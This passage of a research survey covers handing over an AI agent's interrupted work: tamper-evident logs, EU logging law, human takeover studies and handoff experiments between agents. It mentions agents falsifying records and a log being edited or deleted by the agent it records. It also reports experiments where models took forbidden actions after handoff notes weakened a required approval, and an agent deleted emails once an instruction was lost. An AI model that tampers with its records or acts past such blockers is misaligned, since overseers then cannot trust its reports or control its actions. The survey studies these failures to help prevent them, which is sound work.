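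A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the harness had logged refund 137 as paid after the timeout, the chain would preserve that mistake. It can't show that the log is complete either, because the software links only the entries it receives, so a call that nobody logged leaves no gap.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Because of these limits, it matters who writes the log and where it is stored. Many coding agents can run commands and edit files on the same machine as their harness. If the log is an ordinary file there, the agent could delete it while clearing disk space, or change it deliberately. Agents have falsified records in a real incident. A fingerprint chain in the same folder offers little protection, because the agent could recalculate it after changing the log.

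Sharif's draft lets agents with weak or no verified identity log their own actions, provided the record does not name another recorder. For other agents, it recommends that a separate program, such as a gateway that all requests to the payment service must pass through, log the actions and sign the records with its own key. If the agent held the signing key, a valid signature would prove only that the agent, or someone else with its key, signed the entry.

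The draft also suggests storing two copies, one that people can search easily and one that accepts new entries but no changes. Someone other than the agent's operator should control the second, and regularly comparing the two would reveal differences. These are recommendations, so a log can follow the format without them. Wang and colleagues found that the research they surveyed rarely reported tamper-evident traces.

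An independent recorder still captures only what passes through it. A payment gateway would record the request for refund 137 but not an edit to a local settings file. The payment service's own records are a valuable second source for responders, because the agent normally can't edit them and they show what the service did with the request.

### What EU law requires

A log kept to comply with the law may not be useful for a takeover. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. The text lists specific minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. These include the times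 of each use and the people who verified the results.

Article 12 does not require an entry before each action, a list of pending work or a hash chain. A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

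Sharif's August draft, dated after the change, still gives August 2026 as the start, so a company that relied on it for legal advice would get the deadline wrong by more than a year. The draft also attributes to Article 12 a duty to follow recognised standards and a six-month minimum retention period. Neither is in that article, though Articles 19 and 26 do set a six-month minimum.

### How much to record

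The simplest policy is to record everything, since nobody knows in advance which detail a responder will need. Event records need little storage. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields, so all 277 entries of the refund log would take about half a megabyte. An agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes for a year, before compression. Those records contain fingerprints instead of prompts and results, so recording everything would take more space, especially for agents that read long documents.

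Privacy and security are harder problems. A full refund log would reveal who received money and how much. Prompts may contain anything the agent has read, and the arguments of a tool call can include passwords or access keys. Someone who broke into the log might be able to use those to enter other systems.

The audit draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. This protects customers but also withholds details the responder needs. They could see that the agent called the payment tool, but not which customer it tried to pay or the idempotency key they need to resend the request safely. The protection is also imperfect. If a request contains only a customer number and an amount, someone with the customer list can fingerprint likely combinations until one matches.

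A better compromise is to keep the sensitive content in a separate store with tighter access and put a reference to it in the log. Sharif allows this, Honeycomb suggests it for large content, and OpenTelemetry's Python library includes a way to upload content elsewhere. During an incident, the reference helps only if the responder has permission to open that store, even when its usual owner is asleep.

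Honeycomb also describes filtering sensitive data before it leaves the company's systems. Filters can miss a password in an unexpected place or remove too much. An idempotency key is often a long random string that looks like a password, so a strict filter might delete the one value that makes refund 137 safe to retry. The company should test its filter on a sample log before relying on it.

Deleting a customer's data on request creates another conflict because it breaks the hash chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a tombstone, which shows that a record existed and keeps its hash so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. A company should avoid erasing the details of refund 137 until someone has established whether the customer was paid.

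The company can reduce many of these costs by recording more about risky actions than harmless ones. The harness would keep the full request, the earlier value and the reply for every call that changes something. For a call that only reads data, it might keep the tool's name, the time and a fingerprint of the result. The saving could be large, since most of the tools Waghmare and Sufi listed only read data.

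This policy works poorly when a risky action depends on a read that looked harmless. The agent paused the invoice job because of a report it had read, and the responder could not recover the report's contents from a fingerprint. A harness could instead keep everything for a few weeks, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for an initial period, and then delete the reads that no important action depended on. Provenance links would help identify those reads, but imperfectly, because a model's prompt often includes most of what the agent has read so far.

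## Experiments with people who take over or read an agent's record

Even if the refund agent's harness had recorded each intention and result, the earlier settings, and a link to the billing error report, someone would still have to read that record at night and decide what to do before the invoice job is due. The closest experiments involve pilots and drivers who take over from automation, doctors who hand patients to the next shift, and people who check the work of AI agents.

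### Why watching is poor preparation

Research on cockpits and control rooms suggests that people who take over from an agent benefit less than one would expect from having watched it all along.

Psychologists call a person's grasp of a changing situation their situation awareness. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes its three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the refund case, a responder has to perceive that the invoice job is off, comprehend that the agent switched it off because of the billing error, and project that switching it back on would send out more wrong invoices.

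People who supervise automation tend to lose some situation awareness. They are then slower to notice a failure and find the right response, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice, and then made the system fail. Poorer situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites the experiment as evidence that passive monitors may still know the low-level facts but understand less of what they mean.

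*User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of cockpit design, cites Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 automation studies. In those studies, operators performed better and had less work as automation increased, but their situation awareness and manual skills declined.

Part of the explanation is that someone in control has to plan and make decisions, while someone monitoring only compares the displays with what they expect to see, and their attention also drifts. Gouraud and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which participants detected over 70% of engine faults when they did the checking themselves, but far fewer when automation did the checking and they had two other tasks. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

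People who supervise AI agents usually have other tasks, since much of the reason for using an agent is to free their time. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a conundrum in which the more reliable a system is, the less aware its operators are of the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. For example, few people would closely watch an agent's fifty-first refund run after the first fifty had gone smoothly.

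These findings apply only partly to agents. A stopped agent gives the responder at least a few minutes to read, while a pilot has to work out what is wrong with the aircraft still flying. But the pilot was already in the cockpit when the problem began, and a responder who joins after the stop must build all three levels of awareness from the record. A log mostly supplies the first level. The other two depend on a record of what the agent's actions were for and on somebody stating what will happen if nobody acts.

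### How quickly drivers take over

Driving researchers have measured takeovers more often than anyone else. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until it meets a hazard or signals the driver to take over, and the researchers time the driver's response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis, combined 129 such studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes, and age had no consistent effect.

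*Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, another meta-analysis, found that drivers are slower to take over after activities that occupy their hands or block their view of the road.

A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one, though. Drivers respond faster when a hazard is close because they have to do something, and they generally use extra time when they have it. Takeover time doesn't show whether the driver understood the situation. A refund responder who restarted the invoice job within ten seconds would score very well on this measure, whether or not they understood the incident.

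So the times are weak evidence of how long a responder needs with an agent's log. The result on alerts probably applies, since people miss a changed status on a dashboard for much the same reason that drivers miss a light. The benefit of having taken over before is also encouraging for companies that rehearse takeovers. But unlike a driver, who can see the road by looking up, a responder who is paying attention still depends on the records.

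### Handovers between hospital shifts

Hospitals have tested the handover itself. When one doctor's shift ends, another takes responsibility for patients whose treatment is unfinished, and an omission can mean a missed drug or a repeated one. I-PASS is a programme that teaches doctors to give this handover in a fixed order. Its name comes from the five parts, which could also organise a handoff note for the refund run:

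| Part | In the hospital | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Urgent: customer 137 may be paid twice, and the invoice job is due tonight |
| Patient summary | What happened and the current plan | 400 refunds owed, 136 confirmed, one unknown, 263 not started |
| Action list | What to do, and who does it | Query refund 137; issue the 251 refunds that need no approval |
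| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and how to respond | If nobody has fixed the billing error, leave the job paused |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the handover and asks questions | The responder restates the plan to a colleague |

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested the I-PASS handover program with trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 per 100 admissions before the program to 18.8 after it, a drop of 23%. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, a drop of 30%. Harm that staff could not have prevented hardly changed, so healthier patients are unlikely to explain the improvement. Spoken handovers still took about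 two and a half minutes per patient.

It's hard to tell how much of this came from the note structure. The hospitals introduced the five parts alongside workshops, role-play, training for senior doctors, feedback from observers and a campaign to keep the habit going. Doctors who knew that their hospital was working on handovers may also have taken more care. Three of the nine hospitals showed no significant reduction in errors. In 2023, many of the same researchers reported on the programme's use in 32 hospitals, where the rate of reported adverse events related to handovers fell by 47%. That result supports the programme as a whole, but the study also compared the periods before and after, so it can't separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

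*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) raises the further difficulty that hospital studies usually count medical errors afterwards and don't measure what a particular handover contained or what the receiving doctor then knew. Such a study could miss a large difference in quality between two notes about the same patient.

Bishop and colleagues had participants work on a simulated task under time pressure and with interruptions, then write a report for whoever would continue. Software combined each report with the system's own records, marked where each fact came from, and flagged contradictions. Over 13 handovers, the combined version preserved more of the useful state than either the report or the records alone. It also contained much less misinformation than a summary that a language model wrote directly from the same two sources.

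The experiment measured usefulness by an estimate of how much searching the report would save, and nobody continued the work. But the reports people wrote contained much advice about strategy that the system records lacked, and a refund responder would need that kind of advice. With no human predecessor to write it, it would have to come from the agent's stated plan or recorded reasoning, if either exists.

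The same paper cites research in which junior doctors preparing handovers relied more on memory when a fact took longer to look up, and made more errors as a result. If checking refund 137 requires three logins and a call to the payment provider, some responders will guess instead.

The final part of I-PASS, in which the receiving doctor repeats the plan back, is the hardest to reproduce in a forced takeover. In a hospital, the person who treated the patient is listening and can correct a mistake at once, but here the agent has stopped. A colleague can compare the responder's version with the log but can't supply anything the log omits.

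### Finding errors in an agent's trace

AI agents leave far more text than a tired doctor does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use that text. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its trace shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

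In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, collecting recipes from a website, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among the completed attempts, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

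The failed pizza order is a small version of the refund responder's problem. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser showed only two. The participant could have found the error only by checking the cart, just as the responder has to check with the payment service.

Nine of the twelve participants found the trace too wordy or repetitive, or had trouble picking out its meaningful steps. Many had wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, when a long trace is most tiring to read. One said that after missing the moment to check, "it's hard for me to go back."

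The second study therefore tested shorter summaries, which the researchers wrote by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one that the agent appeared to have met, followed by the assumptions behind the answer. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, and they could always consult the full trace.

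| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did best with the specification, but they took over two minutes longer and went back to the full trace more often. Each summary had its own set of three tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

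Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One trusted a result because the agent's steps had followed logically from its plan. This suggests that flowcharts may make poor handoff notes. Pausing an invoice job and then issuing refunds one by one is also a reasonable process, but a diagram of it could easily leave out that refund 137 never got a reply.

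For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the relevant parts of the trace and compared this interface with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary interface and 37 of 48 with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

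Participants' confidence changed more. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 4.82 with the new one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed, since the interface ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it. Participants also found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

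The study had only twelve participants, so all of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the interval for the increase in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. The results don't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy either. But they do give a reason to distrust ratings of handoff notes, because a responder who calls a note clear and reassuring may just be more confident in a mistake.

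The setting was also easier than a takeover in one respect, because participants could check the answer by searching the web and redoing the task themselves, as many did. A person taking over from an agent can't check refund 137 by issuing it again.

### What people remember of work they supervised

Three studies of programmers suggest that the person who gave an agent its task may know little beyond what they asked for, though that knowledge might still be a reason for them to be the one who takes over.

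In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four paid close attention at the start, checking files or asking about the task. Once the agent began producing code and running tools, two looked around the room. The title is one engineer's comment on the output.

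Afterwards, without access to the code, none of the four could recall how many functions the script contained, and two understood what the first function did. Four people are too few to establish a general rate, and few programmers would memorise the number of functions. The timing of the lapse matters more, because attention fell during execution, when an agent changes things and is most likely to stop unexpectedly.

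The other evidence on habits is similar. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people adjusted their checking to the perceived stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. That is often sensible, but participants also described staying busy with an AI system without thinking about its content, and some didn't notice at the time that their checking had lapsed.

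In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled experiment. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that students using the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered twelve questions about their own code and had to add features to it with only the chatbot to help.

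Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but their comprehension of it was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which is conventionally a large effect. Adding features was the part of the experiment most like a takeover, because students had to continue the agent's work without it. The agent group did slightly better at this overall because their good code made up for their poor understanding. They did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's first version.

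That result is a fair argument against worrying too much about comprehension. If an agent leaves its work in good order, a successor may manage without knowing how the agent did it. The argument is weaker for the refunds, because a student who misunderstands a web game can use trial and error, which isn't safe with payments.

Students' comprehension scores also varied with how they reviewed the agent's changes. Seven students accepted changes file by file and averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. Six sent their next request, which accepted the changes automatically, and averaged 62%. The file-by-file group had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand, so their skill may explain part of the difference. In a separate exploratory analysis, students whose agents wrote shorter code with proportionally fewer comments understood it better.

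In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) gave ten experienced developers a more realistic job, which was to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines using GitHub Copilot. Sessions lasted up to two hours and fifteen minutes. The researchers counted how many of 136 automated tests each developer's work passed, then asked the developers to explain their process and solution.

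For eight of the ten developers, the two measures agreed, with those who passed more tests also explaining their work better. One of the other two passed 112 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, and told the researchers, "I didn't really look at any files." The other passed 31 tests but scored 10. These are single cases, and the researchers split the group at its midpoint, where two developers were within a test or two of falling on the other side.

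Even so, one such developer is enough to show that a company can't use passing tests to judge who is fit to take over. The developer with no understanding had asked the agent to check its own work in 29.5% of prompts and spent 11.7% of the session watching it run. For the one who understood but made slow progress, the figures were 6.5% and 38%. If the agent had failed halfway through, the second developer would probably have been the better person to take over, despite the much lower test score.

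All three studies tested people right after a session they had taken part in. A responder from another team would know less but could look at the record while answering, unlike the engineers and students who answered from memory.

### Returning to work that is still under way

Across these settings, people seem to do better with a short, organised account than with raw output, as long as they can get from the account to the details. The evidence is strongest for hospitals, where the structure came with a lot of training. The evidence for agents' traces is mixed, because the summary that did best in one small study did not help people find errors any better in the next.

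The closest thing to an experiment in which a record clearly helped people resume live work is a study of simulated drone missions, described in the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*. Supervisors had to leave a time-critical mission for a while, and an interactive timeline of events helped them recover faster and more accurately when they returned.

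The form of the record also mattered. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier test of two replay tools. One played back the missed events as a sped-up animation. The other let the supervisor pick an event on a timeline and see the map as it was at that moment. Picking events was especially helpful, above all after complicated changes. For the refund run, this favours a timeline over a replay of all 277 entries, so that the responder can select "invoice job paused" and see the state at that point.

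But the drone supervisors were returning to their own mission, so they already knew its goal and had seen how it began. A timeline can't remind a responder of a refund run they have never heard of.

Newer studies of AI agents examine other situations that resemble a takeover. *HANSEL* (2026) is a 14-participant test of interactive evidence for checking web agents' answers. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people review an agent's run and then do a related follow-up task, using either a chat or a diagram of the workflow. In both studies, the agent has finished before the person starts. *Omo* (2026) is about people who return to agents they left running, and it identifies recovering the context as the problem that current tools leave unsolved. It proposes an experiment on whether giving each piece of work a place in a virtual space helps people resume it correctly.

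None of these studies interrupted an agent partway through changing a real system and gave its log to someone who hadn't set the task or seen it start, to read while harm was growing. A company choosing a note format for its responders is therefore extrapolating from studies of doctors and drone supervisors.

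## Experiments in which one agent continues another's work

Researchers can interrupt an agent partway through a task, save a copy of its files, and start several successor agents from that copy, each with a different account of the earlier work. This approximates a comparison that is impossible in a real incident, because nobody can stop the same incident several times and give each responder a different record.

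### Taking over a half-finished repair

*Handoff Debt* used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that show whether a repair works. Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, began each repair. The experimenters interrupted it after its first source code edit, after the first test result following an edit, and, in the 31 runs that got that far, after the first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 interruption points.

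Each successor received the original task, the files as Qwen had left them, and one of four views of the earlier work:

- files only, with no history
- the raw trace, with every command, result and message up to the interruption
- a prose summary that Qwen wrote from the trace
- a structured note, with fixed fields that Qwen and the harness filled in

Qwen itself, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral each took over from every point under every view, for a total of 2,172 runs. The experimenters measured effort in events, which are the successor's actions and the results it gets back. The table gives the median number of events and the share of tasks solved.

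| Successor | Files only | Raw trace | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

The study's title refers to the extra effort a successor puts into rediscovering what its predecessor already knew. Raw traces cut this effort by 57% to 59% compared with files alone, and notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The effort was greatest after a failed test, because the files alone don't show which test failed or why Qwen made its last edit.

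The gains in solved tasks were smaller. Raw traces added 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, and notes added 1.1 to 10.5. Of the gains from notes, only Devstral's were large enough to rule out chance with any confidence.

At 61 of the interruption points, Qwen had already fixed the bug, so the successor only had to leave the repair intact. Devstral ended with a broken repair in 23% of these cases when given only the files, and in under 2% when it had a summary. This bears directly on the refunds, because a successor that doesn't know the work is finished may well do it again or undo it.

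These results seem to favour handing over everything, but the median first prompt with the raw trace was 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of note. An agent can take that in at once, while a responder would have to read about 40 pages.

The harness filled in some of the structured note's fields from its logs and the saved files: whether the code had changed, which source files had changed, what other files the agent had left behind, the latest test command, its outcome, the evidence for that outcome, and a label for the state of the work. Qwen wrote the rest: its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the evidence and errors it had seen, what remained uncertain, what might need rolling back, and a recommended next action.

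Structured notes with fixed fields did no better than prose overall, but results varied by bug. On one bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with the structured note succeeded. Its note named the relevant test and included a doubt about the partial fix. On a bug in the testing tool pytest, the successors with the raw trace and the summary succeeded, but the one with the structured note failed. That note didn't make clear whether the tests passed. On another Sphinx bug, only the successor with the raw trace succeeded. These are individual runs, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

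Li and colleagues found a clearer advantage for structure. They had GPT-5.4 continue 739 synthetic tasks that another model had begun, covering conversations, customer orders and progress reports on code. It met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks with a structured note and in 42.8% with a prose summary of the same target length. The length limit cut off the ends of some summaries, and excluding those reduced the advantage of structure but didn't eliminate it. GPT-5.4 did better still with the full history, at 57.9%, and all six models in the study scored higher with it than with the structured note.

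### When the predecessor's trace gets in the way

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), at Amazon's cloud business, reached a different conclusion about full histories in *The Handoff Tax*. They studied a common habit among programmers of starting a task with a cheap model and switching to a stronger one when the cheap one struggles. They also tested switching from a strong model to a cheap one.

They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models: Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger Sol. Each switch happened at one of seven points in the run. The edited files always stayed in place, and the successor received the history through one of four interfaces:

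- the whole trace, as though it were the successor's own conversation
- a summary by the predecessor
- a summary that the successor wrote after reading the trace
- no trace, only the original task and a message that a previous agent had worked on it

To compare pairs of models with different abilities, they calculated what share of the gap between the two models a handoff recovered:

quality recovery = 100 × (R − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak)

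Here R is the percentage of tasks solved after the handoff, and the other two values are the percentages that each model solves alone. On the tasks where a switch happened, Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone solved 79.2%. Opus solved 72.4% when it took over from Haiku without the trace. The recovery is therefore 100 × (72.4 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7), or about 63%. The paper's figure is 64% because it averages the recovery over the seven switch points.

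With the whole trace, Opus recovered only 47% of the gap. The difference was larger for the OpenAI pair, where Sol recovered 36% with Luna's trace and 84% without it. In both pairs, the stronger successor did better when it wasn't shown how its weaker predecessor had worked.

The effect reversed when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. Haiku recovered 50% of the gap with Opus's trace and 28% without it, and Luna recovered 79% with Sol's trace and 53% without it.

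For the Claude pair, continuing from Haiku's trace with Opus also cost more than starting again, at $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku, and would have solved more tasks. Ganz and colleagues calculated this alternative from separate runs of the two models. The refund run can't be started again in this way because its payments have already gone out.

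### Why the two studies disagree about raw traces

The studies disagree less when their results are compared side by side. Each row shows the percentage of tasks that a successor with the edited files solved, without and with the predecessor's trace. The studies used different selections of tasks, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Study | Predecessor and successor | Without trace | With trace |
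|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and colleagues | Haiku to Opus (stronger) | 72.4% | 69.2% |
| Ganz and colleagues | Luna to Sol (stronger) | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| Ganz and colleagues | Opus to Haiku (weaker) | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Ganz and colleagues | Sol to Luna (weaker) | 75.4% | 81.0% |
| *Handoff Debt* | Qwen to Qwen (same) | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| *Handoff Debt* | Qwen to Gemma (slightly weaker) | 42.5% | 49.2% |
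| *Handoff Debt* | Qwen to Devstral (weaker) | 34.3% | 49.2% |

The trace hurt only where the successor was the stronger model. In *Handoff Debt*, neither Gemma nor Devstral did better than Qwen when working from the same files, and Devstral, which did worst, gained most from the trace. Relative ability is therefore the best-supported explanation, particularly because Ganz and colleagues reversed the direction of the handoff while keeping the tasks and models the same. *Handoff Debt* also ran some handoffs from Gemma and Devstral to Qwen. Raw traces saved effort there too, but the paper reports only effort for those pairs, not solved tasks, so these results can't confirm the pattern.

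Ganz and colleagues suggest that a weak model's trace does damage because the stronger model may become anchored on its predecessor's wrong turns. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for this. In tests of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The models' new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. Feedback that the earlier attempt was wrong did not remove the effect.

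The timing of the switches also suggests anchoring. With the trace, Opus recovered 57% of the gap after early switches and 39% after late ones, a fall of 18 points, compared with 9 points without the trace. For Sol, the fall was 14 points with the trace and 5 without it. A late switch leaves a longer trace, which can contain more wrong turns. It also leaves more of the weak model's edits in the files, but the successor inherited those with or without the trace.

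Anchoring can't fully explain the results, because traces full of failures were among the most useful in *Handoff Debt*. After a failed test, the raw trace raised Qwen's share of solved tasks by 12.9 percentage points and Devstral's by 19.4. The trace of a failed attempt contains a bad idea along with evidence that it is bad. A strong model can get that evidence by rerunning the tests, so the trace helps it less than it helps a weaker model, which may never find the evidence otherwise.

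The studies also presented the trace differently. *Handoff Debt* told every successor to treat the material as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth" and to check important claims. Ganz and colleagues normally gave no sign that another model had done the earlier work. In a follow-up with the Claude pair, they added a message disclosing the change of model, and recovery rose from 48% to 55%, still below the 64% that Opus reached without the trace. The message didn't ask Opus to check anything, and nobody has yet given a stronger successor the trace with the full warning from *Handoff Debt*.

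A trace is more valuable when its information doesn't exist anywhere else. In a coding task, most of the predecessor's progress is in the files. Ganz and colleagues also tried tasks that require long web searches, where the findings are mostly in the trace. On those tasks, Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap with Luna's full trace, and needed slightly fewer steps than when it started afresh. The refund run is more like the web search tasks, since the company's files don't show which customers have been refunded, so dropping the refund log would be a mistake whatever the successor's ability.

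The log and the agent's reasoning can be handed over separately, though, and the reasoning seems more likely to mislead. It would make sense to give the successor the log's facts first and label the agent's explanations as claims to check. None of these experiments separated the two within the same trace, so the idea that the reasoning causes the harm is a guess.

### Notes based on earlier notes

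An incident can pass through several successors, and each may write a note for the next. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what such a chain loses, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives of a game and remembered all of them. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The games' designers had been able to fit all the rules into notes of that length.

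All six models learned less when a chain of agents played than when a single agent played every life. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. A fresh agent that received the complete record of screens and actions did about as well as one that had played every life, so the change of agent did not cause the loss.

Liu then let each writer read the complete record before writing, but kept the 300-character limit. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, so most of their loss had come from summarising summaries. A weaker model recovered only 40%, apparently because it was also worse at summarising a full record.

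Telling the writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open did not help. This is a warning about structured notes, because a writer can't fill in a heading with a fact they haven't worked out. The refund run is easier to hand over, since the log already gives the status of each payment. The cause of the billing error may be harder to pass on. If three engineers investigate it over three shifts and each reads only the previous engineer's note, the third probably won't learn of an observation that looked unimportant on the first shift.

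### How a blocker turns into a caveat

A successor can also learn a fact without learning that it forbids something. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* tested this with invented office tasks. In one, an agent must send a summary of a vendor's security before a deadline, but sharing it outside the company requires an approval that nobody has given. A reviewing model that has all the information correctly identifies the missing approval as a blocker. Another model writes the handoff and describes the approval as a formality that can wait until after the summary is sent. The executor, a model that sees the handoff but not the company's full policy, acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

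The study describes a blocker with four fields:

- stop status: the action is forbidden for now
- prerequisite: what has to happen first
- owner: who can make it happen
- fallback: what the successor may do in the meantime

Across 1,296 runs, the reviewer always identified the blocker. When the handoff carried it forward unchanged, the executor never chose a forbidden action. Handoffs that left the approval for someone downstream to resolve led to forbidden actions most often, in 60.8% of cases, and weakened the blocker in 76.7%. Repeated summarising weakened the blocker in 97.2% of cases but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%, so the executor sometimes acted safely even when the handoff had weakened the blocker.

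To test a repair, the experimenters took 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, and gave each one to two executors. Without the repair, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. After the experimenters inserted all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

The fields were not equally important. When the repair omitted the stop status, recognition was only 40.6% and forbidden actions returned in 7.0% of runs. Omitting any one of the others produced no forbidden actions. A related test added one field at a time to newly written handoffs:

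| Field added | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% |
| Owner | 21.9% |
| Fallback | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 0% |

So "finance approval is missing" is a weak warning, even though it is accurate. "Do not issue these refunds" works much better.

However, the executors had instructions to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as optional. The fall to zero therefore shows that models obey a clear label when told to, but not that they would still obey it if a manager demanded the refunds by morning. Inserting the fallback also replaced the action that the handoff recommended, which must have made the safe choice easier.

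Telling the executor to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, which was nearly as effective as repairing the handoff. But 95.3% of the handoffs still had a weakened blocker, so anyone who later relied on the same text without that check would face the original risk.

Blockers can also disappear when a harness compacts a long conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when the user's next message only prompted it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. A separate program that copied the instructions and attached them to the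 summary kept over 90%.

### A handoff note for the refund run

Suppose a model or a program writes the missing note from the refund log, and that the harness sent the request for refund 137 at 20:47. The note could begin with what the responder must not do, using the four fields from the blocker study:

| Do not | Until | Who can settle it | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue the 12 large refunds marked in entry 1 | Finance has approved them | Finance department | Ask for approval, and issue the other 251 |
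| Restart the nightly invoice job | Someone has confirmed that the billing error is gone | Billing manager | Leave the job paused tonight |
| Send refund 137 with a new key | The payment service confirms that the first request failed and can't take effect later | Payment service's support staff | Look it up; if it is missing, resend with the original key |

The rest of the note would describe the state of the work:

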